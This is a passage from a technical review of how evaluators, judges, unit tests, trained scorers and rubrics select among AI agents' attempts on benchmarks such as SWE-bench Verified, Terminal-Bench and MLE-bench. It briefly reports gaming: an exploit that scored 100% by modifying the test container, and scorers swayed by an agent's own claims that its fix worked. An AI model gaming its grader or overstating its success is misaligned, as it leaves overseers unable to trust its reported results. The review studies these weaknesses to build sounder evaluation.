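Comparing every pair becomes expensive as the number of candidates grows: 20 candidates make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues reduce the number with a tournament:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random circle and compare each with its neighbours. Each candidate appears once in the first position and once in the second, so a constant preference for one position cancels out.
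2. Divide one point between the two candidates in each comparison. Candidate i gets 1/(1 + exp(R_j − R_i)), with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earn 0.57 and 0.43 points.
3. Take the k candidates with the highest average as pivots.
4. Compare every other candidate with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
5. Submit the candidate with the highest average over all its comparisons.

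On Terminal-Bench V2, with 20 attempts per task, single attempts succeeded 52.6% of the time. Having a judge compare every pair of attempts raised success to 67.4%, and a tournament with one pivot reached 65.8% with a fifth of the comparisons. The choice of tournament therefore affected success much less than using a judge did.

### How much headroom the judge captures

The main experiments use twenty score levels, eight evaluations and all three criteria, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks.

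| Benchmark and candidates | Single attempt | Chosen by judge | Oracle | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one attempt by each of three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

The Terminal-Bench gain amounts to three of the 89 tasks, so the 38% is very uncertain. The SWE-bench baseline is the average of three models, but a user could run the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 76.8%. The judge added 1.4 points to that score, or 18% of the headroom above it.

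A better judge could fix only some of the remaining failures. Of the 12 Terminal-Bench tasks that remained unsolved, five had a correct attempt that the judge passed over, and the other seven had no correct attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, the judge missed a correct patch on 6.2% of tasks, and another 15.6% had no correct patch.

The same judge can choose individual actions. When Gemini 3 Flash generated nine candidate actions per step instead of one, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 49.8% to 54.3%.

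### Precision against human labels

An agent that stops at the first accepted attempt depends more on its judge's precision than on its pairwise accuracy. Lù and colleagues measured the precision of 12 judges on 1,302 web trajectories that experts had labelled. The best of these judges, which are now old, was based on GPT-4o and had a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the trajectories it accepted had failed. The study also found that the rules web benchmarks use for official grading had a precision of 83.8% but accepted only 55.9% of successful trajectories, so an oracle built on such rules understates how often agents succeed. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

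*VeriCUA* (2026) compares newer evaluators of computer-use agents, which operate applications through the screen. One is a judge that reads the trajectory, another writes and runs checks, and a third explores the application before writing its checks.

| Benchmark and evaluator | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, judge | 69.7% | 15.4% | 79.3% |
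| AndroidWorld, generated checks | 84.8% | 16.9% | 77.8% |
| AndroidWorld, checks after exploration | 87.9% | 7.7% | 90.6% |
| OSWorld, judge | 75.0% | 27.9% | 68.2% |
| OSWorld, generated checks | 78.1% | 25.9% | 70.6% |
| OSWorld, checks after exploration | 71.3% | 13.9% | 80.3% |
| ScienceBoard, judge | 60.0% | 24.8% | 42.9% |
| ScienceBoard, generated checks | 72.5% | 21.7% | 50.9% |

The judge's precision is 25 points lower on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, even though it accepts a slightly smaller share of wrong trajectories, mainly because correct trajectories are rarer on ScienceBoard. The rates in the table imply that about 24% of the ScienceBoard trajectories succeeded, compared with 44% on OSWorld. Precision measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the judge's precision in a search on harder tasks.

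The exploring evaluator can also abstain, and did so on 18% of AndroidWorld cases and 22% of OSWorld cases. The table counts these as rejections, which suits a search that can try again.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a larger improvement, from an evaluator that agrees with human labels about as often as people agree with each other. Its false-positive rate is near zero, compared with at least 45% for the earlier WebVoyager judge and at least 22% for the earlier WebJudge. Suppose 10% of attempts succeed and each evaluator accepts 80% of the successful ones. The share of accepted attempts that actually succeeded is then 16% with a false-positive rate of 45%, 29% with a rate of 22%, and 90% with a rate of 1%. Giving the older judges the same language model as the new evaluator improved them only modestly, so most of the difference comes from how the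 evaluator works.

### Reading the record or inspecting the computer

An evaluator that can use the computer can look for evidence missing from the record. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called VAGEN. It starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions, after another model has removed the agent's plans and opinions from the summary. If this evidence is unclear, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots. If those are also unclear, it runs commands or operates the applications. For example, it can open the order page to check whether an agent bought a book.

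The team compared it with other methods on 361 OSWorld-Verified desktop tasks. Every evaluator used Claude Sonnet 4.5. One set of trajectories came from an agent that also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other came from the weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The table uses human-corrected labels.

| Evaluator | Precision, Claude agent | Accuracy, Claude agent | Precision, UI-TARS agent | Accuracy, UI-TARS agent |
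|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the final screenshot | 85.7% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 79.8% |
| Reads recent screenshots, all actions and the agent's text | 87.7% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 85.3% |
| Relies mainly on probing the computer | 90.0% | 87.3% | 80.2% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 94.0% | 92.9% | 88.5% | 93.4% |

Without its three tools for interacting with the computer, VAGEN could no longer inspect it, and its accuracy in judging the Claude agent fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, measured against the benchmark's own test scripts. The judge that read screenshots, actions and text had almost the same accuracy, 78.1%. Removing only VAGEN's access to earlier screenshots lowered its accuracy to 80.5%, so those screenshots contain evidence that is missing from the final state.

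Some of an evaluator's apparent error can come from mistakes in the scripts used to grade it. VAGEN's precision on the Claude agent is only 79.2% when measured against the scripts, compared with 94.0% against the human labels. Two annotators agreed that the scripts had wrongly rejected 34 of the agent's trajectories, including one in which it changed the browser's language with commands instead of through the menus.

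VAGEN's precision is higher on the Claude agent than on the weaker UI-TARS, although the Claude agent's failures are harder to detect. The published rates imply that VAGEN accepted about 11% of the Claude agent's failed trajectories and 5% of UI-TARS's. Iyengar found the same pattern in unit tests.

Cui and colleagues also derive the success rate that an agent approaches as it makes more attempts, if it submits a random one that the evaluator accepts. This limit is again the evaluator's precision. They assume that the evaluator is equally accurate on correct and wrong attempts. If 20% of attempts succeed, an evaluator with 74% accuracy gives a limit of 42%, and one with 93% accuracy gives 77%. The derivation treats all tasks as equally hard, so these limits are optimistic for tasks of varying difficulty.

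In best-of-N tests, Cui and colleagues found that VAGEN with five attempts matched the other evaluators with eight, but its checks would take about as many steps as the fewer attempts saved. The Claude agent averaged 28.5 steps per attempt and VAGEN averaged 17.4 per check, so five attempts with checks would take about 230 steps, compared with 228 for eight attempts scored by a judge that only reads. Each check also needs access to the computer as the agent left it, and the evaluator must not change the evidence. The team found that VAGEN seldom did so, but recommends running it with limited permissions.

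### When checking is easier than solving

Answers to research questions are often easier to check than to find. One question in BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, asks for a 1992 video game whose series meets several conditions. Finding the game requires a wide search, but anyone given a title can look up its release date and check the other conditions. Zeng, He and colleagues measured this difference on 100 BrowseComp questions in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2026). The open model GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 tool calls to find an answer and 18.0 to check one.

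The evaluator is the same agent with a different prompt. It searches for evidence about a proposed answer and returns a confidence score. With a majority vote, the agent's success rate was 35.7%. Using about 560 more tool calls to find answers raised it to 40.8%. Using about 100 calls to check answers instead, and weighting each vote by the evaluator's confidence, raised it to 45%. With only 100 questions, the gap between 40.8% and 45% could be chance, but checking took far fewer calls.

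Majority voting left a lot of room for improvement. With GLM-4.5, at least one of 32 attempts was correct on 67% of questions, but the majority vote was correct on only 41%. For Qwen3-2507, another open model, the figures were 74% and 22%. Majority votes did worse because wrong answers often outnumbered the correct one. The advantage of checking over solving shrinks on easier questions. On GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, the open model K2 needed 6.2 calls to solve a task and 5.8 to check it. On xbench-DeepSearch, Zeng and colleagues found solving and checking about equally hard and tested only additional search.

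An evaluator can lose its advantage by solving the whole question again. Wan and colleagues designed DeepVerifier to avoid this. They identified 555 errors in failed research trajectories and sorted them into 13 types, such as relying on the wrong source or drawing a conclusion too early. DeepVerifier summarises a trajectory, looks for errors of these types and writes up to three questions about the doubtful claims. A second agent looks up the answers, and a judge then rates the original answer from 1 to 4.

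The team tested it on 90 answers to GAIA web questions, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet throughout. Their precision and recall describe how well each method rejects wrong answers. Converted to acceptance, which matters for selection, the results are:

| Evaluator | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without new research | 48 of 48 | 36 of 42 | 57% |
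| Agent that researches the whole answer | 45 of 48 | 22 of 42 | 67% |
| DeepVerifier | 38 of 48 | 12 of 42 | 76% |

The judge without new research was nearly useless, since accepting every answer would have given 53% precision. DeepVerifier accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected ten correct ones. In a separate test on the full GAIA set, Wan and colleagues had the agent retry rejected answers with feedback, which raised success from about 52% to a peak of 60%. That gain came from revision, so it doesn't measure how well DeepVerifier would choose among independent attempts.

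*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did test selection among candidate answers. Its method splits each question into separate conditions and checks every candidate against the same list. It marks each condition as supported, contradicted or not found, and scores the candidate by the share marked as supported. With GPT-5-mini and four attempts on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, the method answered 60.5% of questions correctly. Missing evidence has to count against a candidate, because giving "not found" the same credit as "supported" lowered accuracy to 50.5%, barely above the 49.5% for a single attempt.

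Averaged over four benchmarks, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 59.2% with one attempt to 67.4% when the method chose among four. Choosing the answer with the highest confidence reported by the generator gave 65.8%, and a majority vote gave 60.1%. The method selected a correct answer 90.7% of the time when one was available, which implies that at least one of the four attempts was correct on about 74% of tasks. It therefore achieved 54% of the possible gain over a single attempt, compared with 44% for reported confidence and 6% for the vote.

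Results on BrowseComp-Plus show that the bottleneck can shift between generating a correct answer and selecting it. With four attempts, Zhao and colleagues' method selected a correct answer 99.2% of the time when there was one, and selecting by reported confidence did so 97.6% of the time. But only about 61% of questions had a correct answer among the four attempts, so perfect selection would have raised the method's success rate by only half a percentage point. With sixteen attempts, success with condition-by-condition checking rose to 70.0%, while methods that gave each answer a single overall score levelled off or improved slowly.

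## Unit tests, trained scorers and their combination in coding agents

A coding agent can run the code it writes, so its evaluator can use the results as well as read the code. Execution helped the judges that Chen and colleagues tested on SQL queries. Software projects offer richer feedback through unit tests, which are short programs that call the code and compare the result with an expected one. A test clearly passes or fails, but it covers only the cases its author thought of.

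### Three sets of tests

A task in SWE-bench Verified involves three sets of tests, and only the last of them is the oracle.

The agent can see the tests already in the project. A patch that does nothing will usually pass them, because they passed while the bug existed. They are more useful as regression tests, which detect damage to features that used to work. A correct patch can also fail them if an old test checks for behaviour the developers now want to change.

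The agent can write further tests to reproduce the bug and check its repair, but the same misunderstanding can then affect both the patch and the test. In the shop example, an agent that thinks a new product should have a rating of zero will write a test that requires a rating of zero, so the test accepts the wrong patch and rejects the right one. A test that crashes because of its own bug rejects every patch.

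The hidden tests come from the developers' fix, and the benchmark runs them only after the agent submits. Some fail on the original code and must pass after the repair, while the rest already pass and must continue to do so. Even these tests can miss a bug or require a detail that is not in the issue, such as the wording of an error message.

### A testing agent and a trained scorer

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) compared written tests with a trained scorer on the same patches. Their generator, an open model with 32 billion parameters, solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt. With 26 attempts per task, at least one was correct on 64.4% of tasks.

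One evaluator is itself an agent. It explores the project, looks at the existing tests and writes a script of ten new ones for the issue. The patches then go through two steps:

1. Run the project's regression tests on every patch. Any patch that falls short of the best regression result scores 0.
2. Give each remaining patch one point for every new test it passes.

The other evaluator is a 14-billion-parameter model that reads the issue, the agent's trajectory and the patch, and, without running any code, answers YES or NO to whether the patch is correct. The patch's score is P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), where P is the probability the model gives to each word. The team trained the model on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful.

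| Evaluator | Tasks solved | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Trained scorer, 26 attempts | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests, 26 attempts | 43.7% | 31% |
| Both, 26 attempts | 51.0% | 55% |
| Oracle, 26 attempts | 64.4% | 100% |

As the number of attempts grew, the success rate rose but soon levelled off with either evaluator alone. It kept rising for longer when the two were combined, from 49.4% with 16 attempts to 51.0% with 26.

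### Why tests level off

Tests often give a correct patch and a wrong one the same number of points. Jain and colleagues call a test distinguishing if the best result among the correct patches differs from the best result among the wrong ones. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the written tests were distinguishing. Many tests passed on the original code, so they didn't reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the developers' own fix, mostly because the tests themselves had bugs.

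A toxic test is one that a wrong patch passes and the correct patches fail. Toxic tests are rare overall, but on some tasks they made up as much as 10% of the tests. Suppose the testing agent writes these ten tests for the shop bug:

| Tests | Patch that returns zero | Patch that returns "no rating" |
|---|---|---|
| Four that check averages for products with reviews | Pass | Pass |
| Four that check that a new product's page loads | Pass | Pass |
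| One that checks that a new product has no numerical rating | Fail | Pass |
| One that checks that a new product's rating is zero (toxic) | Pass | Fail |

Both patches get nine points. Eight of the tests make no difference, and the toxic test cancels the only useful one.

With more attempts, a test is less likely to distinguish correct patches from wrong ones, because a single wrong patch that passes is enough to make it count as a failure. The 20% figure is therefore a strict measure of the tests. A test that rejects nine out of ten wrong patches still narrows the choice, though it may not leave only correct patches.

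### What the trained scorer relies on

The trained scorer seldom produces ties, because its score is a probability, but it may give weight to the wrong evidence. Jain and colleagues measured the model's attention to each part of the trajectory for one incorrect patch to SymPy, a Python mathematics library. Attention measures how strongly each part feeds into the model's answer. The model paid most attention to the agent's own statements that the fix worked and that it had covered the edge cases.

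The team also trained a version of the scorer that took only the final patch as input. Its accuracy on individual trajectories fell from 71.8% to 68.0%, and success with 26 attempts fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They conclude that the scorer depends heavily on the agent's commentary. That is plausible, but the patch-only version also lacked the trajectory's output from commands and tests, which is legitimate evidence.

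### How the hybrid works

The hybrid first keeps only the patches that the trained scorer ranks highest. After the regression check, it counts the tests that each of these patches passes and adds the scorer's probability to the count. Tests are worth whole points and the probability is at most one, so in practice the probability only breaks ties. In the shop example, both patches have nine points, so the hybrid would choose the correct patch if the scorer gave it a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.6.

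Combining evaluators works best when they make different mistakes. By the precision formula, a pass multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by t/f. Suppose this ratio is three for both the tests and the scorer, and one patch in five is correct. If we run just one check, a patch that passes is correct 43% of the time. If we run both and their errors are independent, a patch that passes both is correct 69% of the time.

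Jain and colleagues also tested the hybrid with parts removed or replaced. With the scorer and only the project's existing regression tests, success was 47.4%, so those tests accounted for more than half of the hybrid's gain over the scorer alone. With new tests from an earlier system that doesn't explore the project before writing them, success was 48.8%. Skipping the initial cut gave 49.8%, only six tasks fewer than the full hybrid, which is weak evidence for the team's suggestion that the cut protects against toxic tests.

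Improving evaluation could also be a better use of computation than making more attempts. With 16 attempts, the success rate was 47.6%. Five more attempts raised it to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent instead raised it to 49.3%. The difference is again small, but the testing runs usually used much less computation.

### Scorers for stronger agents

An evaluator that helps a weak generator may not help a strong one. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) tested five evaluators with two versions of Qwen3-Coder as generators, using 32 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified. Its own evaluator is a YES-or-NO reward model like the one in *R2E-Gym*. Agentless and the first DeepSWE evaluator run written tests, while SWE-Gym and the second DeepSWE evaluator are trained scorers.

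| Evaluator | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym scorer | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6% | 67.6% |
| DeepSWE scorer | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 62.0% | 74.6% |

With the stronger generator, three of the four older evaluators scored below the single-attempt rate, and the fourth gained three tasks over it. The losses are within sampling error, but 32 times the computation produced no measurable improvement with these evaluators. SWE-RM gained 7.6 points on the same attempts.

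Much of that advantage comes from the scorer's longer context window. Most earlier scorers were limited to about 32,000 tokens, enough for only 12.5% of these trajectories. When Shum and colleagues limited their model to 32,000 tokens, the success rate was 67.4%. It rose to 70.6% with 64,000 tokens, 73.0% with 128,000 and 74.4% with 256,000, which was enough for every trajectory. The older scorers' poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well a trained scorer can judge a patch when it has the whole trajectory.

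When scorers were trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories, success could fall as the number of attempts grew, but with more than 20,000 it generally rose. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to unfamiliar trajectories that scorers mistakenly rate highly.

### Selection, accuracy and calibration

The paper's main argument is that success in selection is an incomplete measure of a scorer. Shum and colleagues trained two scorers that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But their areas under the ROC curve differed by 0.095, and one scorer's calibration error was three times the other's. When the team trained an agent using the scores as rewards, training went smoothly with the better scorer and collapsed with the other.

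The better scorer gave most correct patches high scores and most wrong ones low scores, so a search could use a single stopping threshold across tasks. The other scorer's ranges for correct and wrong patches overlapped.

Good accuracy and calibration don't guarantee good selection. On the Qwen3-Coder-Max trajectories, the older SWE-Gym scorer had an area under the curve of 0.752 and SWE-RM had 0.768, but the share of tasks solved differed by 9.2 points.

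The measure pools trajectories from all 500 tasks, so it partly reflects how well the scorer separates easy tasks from hard ones. Suppose 90% of attempts succeed on half the tasks and 10% on the other half. A scorer that gives every attempt at an easy task 0.9 and every attempt at a hard task 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, and its pooled area under the curve is 0.90. But it cannot help choose among attempts at the same task, because it gives them all the same score. An evaluation for best-of-N has to compare attempts within each task, while a search that decides when to stop also needs scores that are comparable across tasks.

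### Written criteria in place of tests

A test has to run, and it may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the patch. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, keep the exploration of the project but replace the tests with a rubric, a list of criteria in plain language. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspects the code and writes the criteria. GPT-5 then marks each patch against them without running it. The score is

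S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the patch meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is 1, 2 or 3.

A rubric for the shop bug might require that new pages load (weight 3), that a product without reviews shows no rating (3), that other averages stay the same (2) and that the patch makes no unrelated changes (1). The patch that returns zero fails only the second criterion and scores 6/9, or 0.67. The correct patch scores 1.

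The team compared this rubric method with four alternatives on the same 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. The same models wrote the tests and reference patches and did the grading, so the evaluators differ mainly in what those models produced. No evaluator saw the agent's trajectory.

| Evaluator | Qwen3-32B patches | Headroom captured | Qwen3-Coder-30B patches | Headroom captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
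| Random choice | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Judge that reads the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The rubric did best on both sets, beating the simple judge by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or about 18 and 20 tasks. If the results are treated as independent samples, each lead is only a little over one standard error, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two sets agree.

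Choosing patches with newly written tests worked barely better than picking the patch that most resembled the others. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to two requirements: the tests must run, and they must distinguish between the candidates. *R2E-Gym* found matching weaknesses. The comparison puts tests at a disadvantage in one respect, because it scores patches only on the newly written tests and leaves out the regression tests, which contributed a lot to the hybrid.

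Some rubric criteria are stricter than the hidden tests. On 100 tasks, the team used GPT-5 to review cases in which a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were faulty, for example in requiring one particular repair. These classifications are rough because a model made them, but they suggest that an evaluator isn't always wrong when its score conflicts with the hidden tests.

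### A scorer that sees the answer

The largest gain in recent work comes from an evaluator that an agent couldn't use on a new bug. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict the report that the hidden tests would produce, without running them. Their agent solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts by the average of three predictions for each raised this to 68.2%. On the same attempts, trained scorers from *R2E-Gym* and the OpenHands project reached 59.4% and 59.6%, respectively.

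The scores aren't directly comparable because the new scorer's prompt contains the developers' correct patch, the hidden tests and a bug summary that another model wrote with access to both. The older scorers judge the agent's trajectory without this material. The 68.2% is therefore closer to the result of a noisy oracle than to what an agent could achieve on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

The scorer is still quite noisy. In a separate test, its verdicts were right 75.4% of the time, and the published rates imply that it accepted 77% of correct patches and about 27% of wrong ones. Predicting what a program will do is hard for a model even when it can see the answer. In a smaller experiment, training the scorer to reason in writing before its verdict raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

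### Mistakes in the tests that grade agents

All these success rates assume that the hidden tests are correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave early evidence in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) that such tests can be unreliable. On 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set, the tests could give different verdicts on the same patch when run again. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems that they could check rejected programs that the dataset listed as correct. Some of those problems allow several right outputs, but the tests accept only one.

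Unstable tests inflate coverage in particular, because with many attempts some wrong patch is likely to pass by luck. The task then counts as solvable with a perfect evaluator.

SWE-bench Verified was meant to exclude tasks with bad tests. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts how 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI in 2024. They flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks overall. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the rest. A year later, *UTBoost* found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches. Another team wrote an exploit that scored 100% without solving any task, because the benchmark ran its tests in a container that the patch could modify and relied on their output.

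The program that reads the test results can also be wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) excluded three SWE-bench tasks partly because an empty test report earned full credit. They also dropped 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench because its grader counted skipped tests as passes.

The 26 tasks with lenient tests make up 5.2% of the benchmark, more than the rubric's lead over the simple judge. These tests can favour one evaluator over another, even though they grade every evaluator's choices and not all their verdicts are wrong. A scorer trained on test verdicts may learn to accept patches that such tests wrongly pass, while an evaluator that correctly rejects the same patches loses credit. Small differences between evaluators on this benchmark therefore deserve little weight.

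### How reliable are checks that models write?

Most real bugs have no hidden tests, so the agent's evaluator depends on checks that a model can write from the issue and the code. Yin and colleagues measured how well current models write such checks. For each task, each model wrote one program that accepts or rejects any proposed solution. The team ran these programs on valid solutions, including unusual ones, and on invalid ones, including deliberate attempts to fool the check. The 222 tasks cover tool calls, changes to databases and apps, and 47 code repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

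All 19 models wrote checks that were too strict. Depending on the model, the checks rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. GPT-6 Astra's checks had the best balance, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones. On the code tasks, the average model's checks accepted 40.2% of valid patches.

The errors are concentrated in a minority of tasks. In the records the team analysed, about 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections came from checks that rejected every solution to their task, right or wrong. In a separate batch from GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the 222 checks rejected every solution.

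Two code tasks illustrate the cause. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the check rejected all four valid patches because they edited a certain folder, although the issue allowed such edits. For a bug in the web framework Django, the check wrongly rejected changes to certain files. The model had tested this check only with a patch to a different file, so the check passed, and more tests of that kind wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

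In best-of-N, a check that rejects everything is less harmful than a toxic one, because all the patches tie and another evaluator can choose among them. Such a check is much worse for an agent that keeps trying until a patch passes, because the agent will use up its budget however many correct patches it writes. The agent can't easily tell this from a hard task on which all its patches really are wrong.

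The software around a model also affects the quality of the checks it writes. Zhang and colleagues had the model GLM-5.2 write checks in eight harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. They measured the checks' agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and counted a missing verdict as an error. On 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, κ ranged from 0.40 to 0.72 across the harnesses.

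Their own harness, Veritas, had the highest agreement, slightly ahead of the next harness at 0.69. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, however, OpenAI's Codex harness scored 0.72 and Veritas 0.69. Veritas describes to the model what evidence the check will receive and gives it nine rules, such as to check the type of an error but not its exact message. Most of the test patches were artificial, such as an empty patch or the developers' fix with one line missing, and an agent's plausible mistakes may be harder to catch.

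The checks from Veritas were still too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. Zhang and colleagues found that official tests tend instead to accept wrong solutions, so scoring a check by its agreement with those tests can penalise it for correctly rejecting a wrong solution.

### Which evaluator to use

When the project can be run, the evidence favours combining its regression tests and some new tests with a trained scorer. Tests alone are a poor guide when many patches get the same test results, and the scorer can't confirm by itself that the code works. When the project is hard to run, a rubric written after exploring the code has worked better than reading the patch alone. A scorer that reads a strong agent's long trajectories needs enough context to take them in full, since the older evaluators gave such an agent no measurable benefit.

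Nobody has yet compared the hybrid, SWE-RM and the rubric method on the same patches, so how they rank is unknown. A better evaluator would not solve most of the remaining tasks in these experiments, because most had no correct patch to select. In *R2E-Gym*, the hybrid failed to select an available correct patch on 13.4% of tasks, while on another 35.6% none of the 26 attempts was correct. For the rubric with Qwen3-Coder, the shares were 11.4% and 34.4%.

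## Validation scores as guides in machine-learning research agents

Coding agents are guided by tests that pass or fail, but an agent that builds machine-learning models can get a numerical score by running each model on examples with known answers and counting the mistakes. In MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, the agent receives labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs. It searches over programs, each of which trains a model and predicts the test answers. The agent holds back some of the labelled data, called validation data, and scores each model on it. When time runs out, it submits the program with the best validation score, and the benchmark grades that program's predictions against hidden test answers. The run earns a medal if it would have placed high enough among the human competitors.

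### How a measured score goes wrong

A validation score measures the same quantity as the final grade on similar data, but uses a limited number of examples. If a model is right 90% of the time, its score on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so a search can't reliably rank models that differ by half a point.

Validation scores rank programs less reliably if each program splits the data differently. Suppose one model is 90% accurate and another 91%. If each is scored on a different 1,000 examples, the worse model scores higher about 22% of the time. If both are scored on the same 1,000 examples, and one is right and the other wrong on 5% of them, this falls to about 8%, because most of the luck in which examples are drawn affects both models equally.

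In many research agents, each program also calculates and prints its own score, so a bug in the program can make the score wrong. In *AIRA_2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) traced the perfect score in the chatbot contest to such a bug, which produced an error of 0.0 whatever the model predicted.

Finally, the agent keeps reusing the same validation data. As with any noisy evaluator, the top score tends to overstate the program's quality. Each new program builds on earlier winners, so quirks that suit the validation examples can accumulate.

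### Choosing the winner by test score

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much these errors hurt agents' results in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*. They ran agents on 22 of the MLE-bench competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt and DeepSeek R1 as the main generator. The validation score came from five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts, trains the model five times with a different part left out each time, and averages the scores on the left-out parts. The best agent won medals in 47.7% of attempts. That rate is now out of date, as *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports medals in 70.2% of attempts on all 75 competitions.

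The team then replaced the validation score with the test score, which serves as the oracle. Using it only to choose the final submission raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 points (9 to 11.6 in the paper's detailed results), depending on the search algorithm. Using it to guide the search as well gave a total gain of 9.4 points with Monte Carlo tree search and 12.4 with evolutionary search, which keeps a population of programs and modifies or combines them. The total gain was 15 to 16.6 points with two greedy agents, which always modify the top-scored program.

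For tree search and evolutionary search, the whole gain came from a better final choice. Validation scores were good enough to guide those searches to a good program but not to identify it at the end. For the greedy agents, a better final choice closed a little over 60% of the gap, and better guidance during the search closed the rest. Greedy agents are probably more vulnerable because they can spend the rest of a run on a single overrated program.

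These figures overstate what a realistic evaluator could gain, because the oracle selects programs using the same test data that determines the grade. If 50 equally good models were each 90% accurate and made independent errors on 1,000 test examples, the top scorer would land about 2 points above its true accuracy. Real models share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but some of the oracle's gain is still luck on the test set. The best of the three programs with the top validation scores gained about 10%, which is a more practical result. The validation ranking was therefore usually close to right, but not accurate enough to reliably pick the best program for a single submission.

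Longer searches made the problem worse. In 90-hour runs, the tree-search agent's medal rate began to fall after about 50 hours. A greedy agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then also fell. Validation scores kept rising for both agents.

### The operators that modify programs

Toledo and colleagues also found that the generator can limit search. Their agents write and change programs through operators, which are prompts for jobs such as drafting a new program, fixing a bug or improving a working one. When the agents used the operators from an earlier agent, AIDE, replacing greedy search with tree search or evolutionary search made almost no difference. Changing how strongly the tree search favoured less-visited programs didn't help either.

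The team then rewrote the operators, using new prompts to request simple programs first and more complex ones later. When the agent drafts or improves a program, it sees only earlier attempts made from the same starting point, which encourages variety. When it debugs, it sees the whole chain of previous fixes so that it doesn't undo them. With greedy search unchanged, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching from greedy to tree search then added only about 1.5 points.

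On these numbers, the operators mattered more than the search algorithm, and using an oracle to make the final choice would have mattered more than either. But Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that noisy evaluation confounds comparisons of search algorithms, so it may have hidden the benefit of a better one.

### A fixed and hidden validation set

*AIRA_2* takes scoring away from the agent. Its procedure, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, works as follows:

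1. Before the search, divide the labelled data once into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every program uses the same division.
2. Hide the labels of the last two parts from the agent.
3. When the agent submits a program, run and score it in a separate container. The agent sees only the score.
4. After the search, choose the submission by its score on the part that played no role in the search.

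The team ran the system three times on each of 30 competitions, with Gemini 3.0 Pro as the generator, and then removed one component at a time. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is roughly the percentage of human entries the agent would have beaten.

| Configuration | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agent scores its own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
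| Independent attempts instead of evolutionary search | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
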